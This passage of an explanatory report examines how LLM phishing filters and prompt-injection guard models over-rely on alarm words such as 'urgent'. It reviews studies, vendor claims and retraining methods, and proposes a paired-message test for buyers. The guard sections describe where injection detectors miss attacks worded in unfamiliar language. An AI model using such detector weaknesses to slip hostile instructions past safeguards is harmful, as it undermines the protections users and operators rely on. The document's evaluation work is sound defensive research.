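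The step-by-step prompt and the listed criteria both name urgent language and requests for sensitive information, yet the step-by-step prompt led to fewer false alarms in every model. Naming these cues therefore cannot account for all the extra errors with the listed prompt. One difference is that the listed prompt tells the model to "base" its judgement on the criteria, while the step-by-step prompt tells it to "consider" them. The listed prompt also treats a lack of professional structure as a warning sign, which could count against any hastily written but honest email.

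This isn't a good test of reasoning either. The step-by-step prompt told models to do the analysis internally and return only a label, whereas the step-by-step prompts that helped in Yuan and colleagues' experiments had models write out their reasoning. The sample is also very small, and some of the figures are puzzling. For example, a recall of 87.5% would mean catching 17.5 of 20 emails. The researchers also ran the listed criteria on 2,000 emails, where accuracy was 95% for GPT-4o, 94% for Claude and 88% for Grok-3, but they report no results for the other two prompts on that set.

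### Asking about suspicion instead of intention

An operator can also change the question without naming any cues. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues asked five models to describe the intention of 20 emails and, separately, to rate how suspicious each email was. Fifteen were phishing or spam and five were legitimate. The models detected more of the malicious emails when asked about suspicion, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all 20 emails correctly that way.

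The researchers conclude that priming models to be suspicious improved detection without increasing false positives, but they also report that Mistral Large had "extensive false positives" when primed. The test included only five legitimate emails, too few to measure a modest increase in the other models.

They then asked two models the suspicion question about 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones, counting a score of at least 50 out of 100 as a flag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. GPT-4o caught about 26% and flagged two legitimate emails. With only 18 legitimate emails, Claude's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%. This larger test did not include the intention question, so it measures how well primed models perform but not how much priming helps. The gap between the two models shows that the same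 question can work very differently in different models.

An earlier study with a similar design, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), found the same advantage for the suspicion question. When asked only about intention, Claude recognised the malicious purpose of three of the four ordinary phishing emails (75%) but one of the four written by GPT-4 (25%). In the same study, repeatedly asking Google's Bard whether anything could be suspicious often raised its estimate by 10 to 20 percentage points each time, until it reached 100% even for harmless emails. The emails had not changed, so the increase must have come from the questioning.

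A model asked for the intention of a fake invitation may answer that the sender wants to recruit researchers, which accurately describes the email's stated purpose. To answer the suspicion question, the model has to judge whether that purpose is genuine. These results therefore do not mean that models do worse when they attend to intent, but an operator who wants a judgement of intent has to ask about harm as well.

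### Varying words and instructions together

None of these studies varies trigger words and instructions together. PhishNChips consists entirely of synthetic emails, and Litvak left out slower reasoning models because of their cost. Its verdicts are also binary, which can hide uncertainty. When *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* let models answer "uncertain", GPT-4.1 gave that answer for 54 of 243 legitimate websites and flagged another 7 as phishing. If it had been forced to choose, its false positive rate could have been anywhere from 3% to 25%, depending on how the prompt led it to classify the uncertain sites.

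A better experiment would run the four-cell test, with matched pairs of emails, under at least three prompts:

- a minimal prompt that asks only for a label
- a prompt that names urgent language as a warning sign
- a prompt of the same length that names an unrelated warning sign, such as spelling errors

The last prompt is a control, since any list of warning signs might make a model flag more emails. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* could supply the starting emails because it labels urgent language separately from its other signals. Researchers would still have to edit the emails so that the two in each pair differed only in their trigger words.

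The invented figures below show how many of 100 harmless emails a model might flag under three different explanations.

| Explanation | Minimal prompt, no trigger words | Minimal prompt, trigger words | Urgency prompt, no trigger words | Urgency prompt, trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model already relies on the words | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| The prompt creates the reliance | 5 | 8 | 5 | 30 |
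| The prompt makes the model more suspicious of everything | 5 | 8 | 27 | 30 |

Subtracting the words' effect under the minimal prompt from their effect under the urgency prompt shows whether the prompt creates the reliance. The difference is 22 points (25 minus 3) if it does and zero under the other two explanations. A tester who used only emails with trigger words could not tell the last two rows apart, because both would show a rise from 8 to 30.

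With 100 separate emails in each cell, this difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so a real study would need several hundred per cell. It should also record a numerical score for each email. If a model already gives slightly higher scores to emails with trigger words, a prompt that lowers its threshold could make it flag those emails first, and the prompt would seem to have created a reliance on trigger words that already existed.

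## Consequences for security filters and ways to reduce the reliance

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 5,000 are phishing, and its filter catches 95% of the phishing. Alarm words such as "urgent" and "password" appear in 5% of the legitimate messages. The filter wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate messages that contain these words and 0.1% of those that don't. With these invented figures, the mail divides as follows.

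| | Messages | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 5,000 | 4,750 | 95% |
| Legitimate, with alarm words | 49,750 | 4,975 | 10% |
| Legitimate, without alarm words | 945,250 | 945 | 0.1% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,670 | 1.1% |

The filter flags about 0.6% of legitimate mail, and only 45% of its flags are correct. Mail with alarm words accounts for 84% of the false alarms. If the filter flagged legitimate mail at 0.1% whether or not it contained alarm words, it would raise 995 false alarms instead of 5,920, and 83% of its flags would be correct.

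The overall rate also depends on the organisation's mail:

false positive rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂

Here a is the share of legitimate mail that contains alarm words, f₁ is the false positive rate on that mail, and f₂ is the rate on the rest. In a department where a is 20% instead of 5%, the same filter would have a false positive rate of about 2.1%. A rate measured on one organisation's mail may therefore be badly wrong for another's.

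Much of the legitimate mail with alarm words comes from banks warning customers about suspicious payments, IT departments announcing expiring passwords, and security teams describing, and sometimes quoting, current scams. Recipients often need to act on these messages quickly, so a blocked fraud alert can do more harm than a blocked newsletter.

False alarms also take up analysts' time. According to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*, Microsoft says that 90% of emails reported as phishing are harmless and that reviewing each one can take up to 30 minutes. At 30 minutes each, the 5,920 false alarms in the example would take 2,960 hours to review. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how analysts who face too many alarms struggle to tell real threats from false ones. A filter's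 false alarms can therefore lead analysts to overlook attacks that it caught.

### Calm malicious messages

The 95% recall can be an average of equally uneven results. Suppose 4,500 of the 5,000 phishing emails contain alarm words, and the filter catches 99% of those but only 59% of the 500 calm ones. It then misses 45 emails with alarm words and 205 calm ones, or 250 in total. If attackers wrote half their phishing emails in calm language, the same filter's recall would fall to 79%.

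Lowering the threshold is a poor way to catch calmly worded phishing. It would also flag many legitimate emails that contain alarm words, because these already score higher than other legitimate mail.

Microsoft lists two kinds of calm attack in its documentation for Defender for Office 365, its email security product. "Contact establishment" covers generic messages sent to check whether an inbox is active and start a conversation. "Task fraud" covers short, seemingly safe requests for help. The first message in such an attack may contain nothing that distinguishes it from a colleague's note. A filter that reads only the text must then either let both through or block both.

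### Retraining on harmless uses of trigger words

Developers can try to weaken a shortcut by adding training examples that contradict it. Li and Liu did this for their guard model, InjecGuard, in five steps:

1. They trained a DeBERTa model on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 attacks. The attacks included 435 that GPT-4o-mini had written in formats such as emails, web pages and spreadsheets.
2. They gave the trained model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.
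3. They collected the tokens that the model flagged, each of which revealed a bias.
4. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens, and a language model checked the texts for harmful content.
5. They added the 1,000 texts to the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

The table shows how each change to the training affected the percentage of texts flagged, calculated from the published scores.

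| Training | NotInject | Ordinary harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 24.8 | 21.5 | 70.2 |
| Public datasets and 1,000 harmless texts, from scratch | 10.6 | 15.3 | 71.6 |
| Public datasets and 435 extra attacks | 35.7 | 18.6 | 76.0 |
| All of these, with the harmless texts added by further fine-tuning | 31.9 | 17.9 | 74.8 |
| All of these, from scratch (InjecGuard) | 12.7 | 14.3 | 77.4 |

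The 435 extra attacks made up only 0.6% of the training data, yet false alarms on NotInject rose by 11 percentage points. These examples helped the model catch more attacks, but apparently also strengthened its reliance on trigger words. Developers who add new attacks to a training set should therefore also add harmless texts in the same formats and with similar vocabulary.

Training the model from scratch with the 1,000 harmless texts reduced false alarms on NotInject by 23 points, while further fine-tuning the existing model on them reduced false alarms by only 4 points. This may be because a model that already relies on a shortcut makes few errors on its training data, so a small correction changes little.

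Li and Liu compared their method with an existing technique for reducing shortcuts. That technique lowered the false-alarm rate on NotInject to 13.3%, nearly as low as their method did, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught from 76.0% to 65.5%. InjecGuard caught slightly more attacks after retraining, so its drop in false alarms did not come from flagging less of everything.

### Whether InjecGuard's gain is independent of its test

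Some of InjecGuard's success on NotInject may come from a shared style, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the extra training texts from the same prompt used for the test sentences. The two sets of trigger words came from different procedures, though.

The results on other text suggest that some of the improvement is real. Adding the 1,000 texts and retraining from scratch reduced false alarms from 18.6% to 14.3% on ordinary harmless text, which GPT-4o-mini did not write from the NotInject prompt. This 4-point gain is much smaller than the 23-point gain on NotInject. Ordinary text contains fewer trigger words, so we would expect a smaller gain, but the shared style may also explain part of the difference. In Shire and Kim's similar experiment, added training examples almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts the researchers had written but barely changed the rate on public ones.

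The method also scans only single tokens, so it cannot detect shortcuts that depend on two words together, or on position or formatting. A false positive rate of 14.3% on ordinary text would still be far too high for most email. On the 995,000 legitimate messages in the example above, it would produce about 142,000 false alarms.

A better test would use harmless prompts written by different people or models, with trigger words the developers had not seen. Its attacks should also be new, so that the developers can check whether detection has suffered.

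### Training for a particular application

Legitimate text varies between applications, so some developers train a guard for each one. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) created prompts for six kinds of chatbot, which handle shopping, Covid, films, stocks, travel and Python programming. Each malicious prompt begins with a normal request for the chatbot, followed by a harmful instruction. The harmless prompts have a similar structure but combine trigger words from NotInject with a legitimate second request.

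They then trained a guard, CaptureGuard, for three of these applications. The training data combined the new prompts with the public datasets used for InjecGuard. The table gives the percentage of attacks each detector missed and the percentage of harmless prompts it flagged.

| Application | CaptureGuard, missed | CaptureGuard, false alarms | GPT-4o, missed | GPT-4o, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
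| Stocks | 0.15 | 0.00 | 16.38 | 5.81 |
| Films | 0.00 | 2.05 | 7.48 | 9.35 |
| Python | 0.00 | 2.05 | 13.72 | 2.64 |

These results are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4o generated both the training and the test prompts. On NotInject, CaptureGuard flagged 21.0% of the harmless sentences, compared with InjecGuard's 12.7%, even though CaptureGuard's training data included trigger words from NotInject. A guard can evidently learn that a word is harmless in one setting and still treat it as suspicious in another.

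CaptureGuard also caught only 54.8% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark, so its near-perfect detection did not carry over to other kinds of attack. Kholkar and Ahuja acknowledge that relying on GPT-4o may have biased the benchmark, and they recommend using several generators.

The study's results for existing guards need more caution. In five of the six applications, InjecGuard missed at least 98% of the attacks and flagged at least 98% of the harmless prompts. A simple error, such as swapped labels, could explain this more easily than reliance on trigger words, because a guard that reacted to such words would not also miss nearly every attack. Swapped labels would also explain why Fmops flagged nothing in this study, when Li and Liu had found that it flagged more than 90% of both NotInject sentences and attacks.

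Training on local examples is still sensible. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a guide for developers, recommends fine-tuning the company's guard model on data from the application it will protect. But the developer should reserve some of that data for testing.

### Changing what the training rewards

Meta also changed the training method. According to the model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, ordinary training can lead a guard to overfit to the particular harmless prompts it sees, so Meta added a training penalty for extreme scores on harmless prompts. On Meta's private benchmark, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% for the first version to 97.5% for the larger model in the second series. Meta attributes the increase to the new penalty, though it also expanded the training data.

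Outside tests of Prompt Guard 2 have given much less consistent results. It caught only 36.9% of attacks in Shire and Kim's study. On a documentation page called *Prompt Guard 2*, the software organisation Mozilla.ai reports a recall of 97.3% on one set of attacks but an F1 score of only 0.24 on another dataset. If the guard raised no false alarms on that dataset, it caught about 13% of the attacks. The false positive rate on NotInject was 3.2%.

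Meta's stated aim of detecting "explicit, known attack patterns" that try to override earlier instructions helps explain the difference. Meta also says that prompts similar to known attacks reliably score highest. This can be useful in a filter, but resemblance does not establish intent, and the model may miss an attack in unfamiliar language.

LLaDA-Guard compares how well the whole text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Lek and colleagues trained it on 40,000 examples, both to separate the two labels and to predict the words of the text given the correct label. It flagged about half as many harmless PHTest prompts as WildGuard did.

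LLaDA-Guard's confidence also matched its accuracy better than Qwen3Guard's did, with an average calibration error of 0.088 compared with 0.138. This matters for operators who send uncertain messages to a person for review, because a message the guard misclassifies with 99% confidence would not reach the reviewer. But the method needs more computation, because the guard has to fill in several partly hidden versions of each text under both labels.

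### Evidence beyond the text

A filter can use details of an email's sender, links and attachments as well as its words. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen-2.5-72B on the PhishFuzzer emails with and without these details. The table shows the results.

| | Gemini, text only | Gemini, all data | Qwen, text only | Qwen, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing passed as valid | 33 | 13 | 1,190 | 882 |
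| Spam correctly identified | 28.7% | 24.7% | 25.1% | 19.1% |

The number of valid emails that Gemini labelled as phishing also fell, from 398 to 215. The extra data therefore reduced both misses and false alarms for Gemini, whereas changing the threshold could not have reduced both. Qwen had labelled only 29 valid emails as phishing when given the text alone, so it improved mainly by missing fewer phishing emails.

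Spam detection worsened because both models labelled more spam as valid. Unwanted advertisements often come from real companies with real websites, so accurate sender data can make them look legitimate. For a filter meant to detect harmful intent, this error is less serious than letting phishing through.

One email shows how the extra data can help. The dataset labelled an enquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory as phishing, and Gemini labelled all seven versions of it spam when it saw only the text. With the extra data, Gemini labelled all seven valid. The study's researchers investigated and found that the enquiry was genuine, so Gemini's second label was right and the dataset's was wrong.

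The benefit may be smaller on real mail, because Gemini 2.5 Flash invented much of the sender, link and attachment data. Its instructions allowed only deceptive domains in generated phishing but allowed real company domains in spam and valid mail, which made the domain an unusually strong clue to phishing. Real attackers also use compromised websites and legitimate cloud storage, according to *Seeing the Full Picture*, a guide from the email security company Proofpoint.

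A model can also rely too much on the new metadata. In Litvak's experiment, a prompt that told models to trust matching sender and link domains caused them to miss phishing emails whose domains matched. Operators should therefore test filters on emails whose metadata looks safe but whose request looks malicious, or the reverse.

Cloudflare's *From reactive to proactive* (2026) describes how language models tag unwanted emails with features such as intent and urgency. The company used these tags to collect examples of phishing disguised as sales offers, then trained a smaller model to detect such emails. The company's email filter combines that model's score with the sender's reputation, the behaviour of links and past activity before it blocks a message.

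After Cloudflare introduced the new model, the number of these phishing emails that users reported as missed fell from an average of 965 a day to 769. These figures come from a filter in actual use, but they don't show what caused the fall. Attackers may have sent fewer such emails, or users may have reported a smaller share of them. Cloudflare gives no false positive rate, so it is also unclear whether the filter blocked more honest sales offers.

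### Product claims and documented performance

Companies increasingly advertise that their filters detect intent. Microsoft offers, on a product page, to "Detect attacker intent with 99.99% accuracy". Cohen (2025), in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish*, reports that the system identifies phishing with 99.9998% accuracy and blocks 1 million emails a day.

Cohen does not explain how Microsoft measured that accuracy. If it is the share of blocked emails that were phishing, the model wrongly blocks about two emails a day. If it is the share of all emails that the model classified correctly, the number of wrong blocks depends on how many emails it checked. A filter that flagged nothing would be 99.5% accurate on the mail in the opening example, so accuracy on all mail is a poor measure of detection. Below Cohen's post, a customer asks whether Microsoft marks the emails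 the model blocks, so that an organisation can assess the model's effect.

Some published figures cover only one type of error. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware, but that figure doesn't measure how much legitimate mail Gmail blocks. Microsoft (2026) compares Defender with other filters by the number of serious threats each missed per 1,000 users. From February to April 2026, Defender missed 59% fewer than its closest competitor among the email gateways. The comparison includes no false positive rates, so a filter could do well in it by blocking too much.

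Competitors' measurements can also conflict. Proofpoint compared its own filter with Microsoft's in 696 organisations and found that a median of 27.1% of the threats it blocked had got past Microsoft's. But Proofpoint counts the threats its own filter detected, so any false alarm it raised would count as a miss by Microsoft's. The company recommends that customers distrust vendors' comparisons and run a trial on their own mail.

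Proofpoint publishes a false positive rate of less than one in 30 million messages for its filter, but does not explain how it finds the errors. If it relies on complaints, the true rate could be higher, because people may never learn that a message was blocked.

Independent tests avoid some of these conflicts of interest. Virus Bulletin (2026), a security testing organisation, recorded no false positives for either of the two products it certified in a May 2026 test. Microsoft 365's basic filter let through none of 3,704 phishing samples. But a test can easily miss false positives on legitimate mail that sounds alarming. If it included only 50 such messages and a filter let them all through, the filter could still wrongly flag up to about 6% of such mail.

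Microsoft also offers customers some of the data they need to make their own assessment. According to Redmondmag (2025), a dashboard shows each organisation the false positive and false negative rates on its own mail. The rates rely partly on users' reports, so they are likely to omit errors that nobody noticed.

### Human review and written explanations

Companies also use language models to check messages after a filter or a user has flagged them. Microsoft describes its Phishing Triage Agent as a language model that judges the intent of reported emails instead of relying on fixed rules. Microsoft says the agent can use analysts' corrections once someone has approved them.

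Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, describes a related system for emails that customers send to Microsoft for analysis. The system combines language models with older machine-learning models and human review. Human graders previously did most of the analysis, which caused delays and inconsistent verdicts.

Pinkston also reports that the triage agent improved verdict accuracy by 77%. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy, since it could mean a rise from 50% to 88.5% or from 20% to 35%. It also doesn't show whether the agent handles calm attacks and alarming legitimate mail equally well.

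Reviewers may see an explanation with the verdict, and a wrong explanation can mislead them. When Cloudflare first tested written summaries of its email detections, the model often invented information about messages. Cloudflare's *Cloudy Summarizations of Email Detections* describes such errors as dangerous in email security.

Even an accurate explanation can emphasise surface features. Mishra (2025), in *Submissions Response Using AI for Enhanced Result Explainability*, gives a sample explanation that Microsoft's system might produce for a malicious email. It mentions a suspicious sender address, but also "excessive promotional language and emojis". It then says the link leads to a login page, which it calls a standard way to reach internal resources. A reviewer would need to notice that a suspicious sender linking to a login page is much stronger evidence than emojis.

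Reviewers should therefore also see the original message and its metadata, and check some of the messages the filter passed. If they see only flagged mail, they can correct false alarms but can't find the calmly worded attacks that got through.

### A test for buyers and developers

Before an organisation adopts a filter, it can test the filter for keyword reliance on its own mail, with the filter's normal settings. The test should include the exact prompt the operator plans to use, because a prompt can change which cues a model uses.

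1. Collect legitimate messages from the organisation's own mail, including notices from its banks, IT department and security team. Collect malicious messages from past incidents, including calm ones, and disable their links and attachments. Leave out anything that the developer used for training.
2. Write a matching version of each message, so that every pair has the same purpose and differs only in its alarm words. This fills all four cells of the test. A second person should confirm that the purpose has not changed. Add a control version with a neutral word in place of the alarm word.
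3. Choose the threshold on separate mail and keep it fixed. Also fix the model version, the prompt and the metadata.
4. Run every message at least three times and record each verdict, along with the score if the filter provides one. This shows how often verdicts change at random.
5. Report the error rate in each cell, and count how many pairs changed in each direction.
6. Multiply the error rates by the number of such messages that the organisation receives.

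The fifth step might produce the following invented results for 400 harmless pairs.

| | Flagged without alarm words | Passed without alarm words |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged with alarm words | 4 | 36 |
| Passed with alarm words | 2 | 358 |

The filter flags 40 messages (10%) with alarm words and 6 (1.5%) without them, so the words add 8.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Only 2 pairs were flagged only without the words, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. For the 49,750 legitimate messages with alarm words in the opening example, the words would cause about 4,200 extra false alarms.

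Four hundred pairs are enough to detect a large effect of alarm words, but not to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. To measure that rate, the organisation should also run the filter on several thousand ordinary legitimate messages, without blocking any, and have people check every message it flags. Even 3,000 messages with no false alarms would show only that the true rate is probably below 0.1%.

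Checking a random sample of passed mail is a poor way to measure misses. In the opening example, only about one in 4,000 passed messages is phishing, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would probably find none. Measuring misses therefore requires the malicious test messages, which should go to test inboxes so that no employee acts on them.

To compare two filters, the organisation should give both the same messages over the same period. Proofpoint recommends getting the raw data and separating automatic detections from those staff made by hand. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* allows comparisons only between scores that share the same dataset version, labels, metric, threshold rule and testing software. It also records whether a guard was trained on the test data.

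The organisation should repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model or someone changes the prompt. It should keep some message pairs private and replace them from time to time, because a developer who has seen the test can train a filter to pass it.
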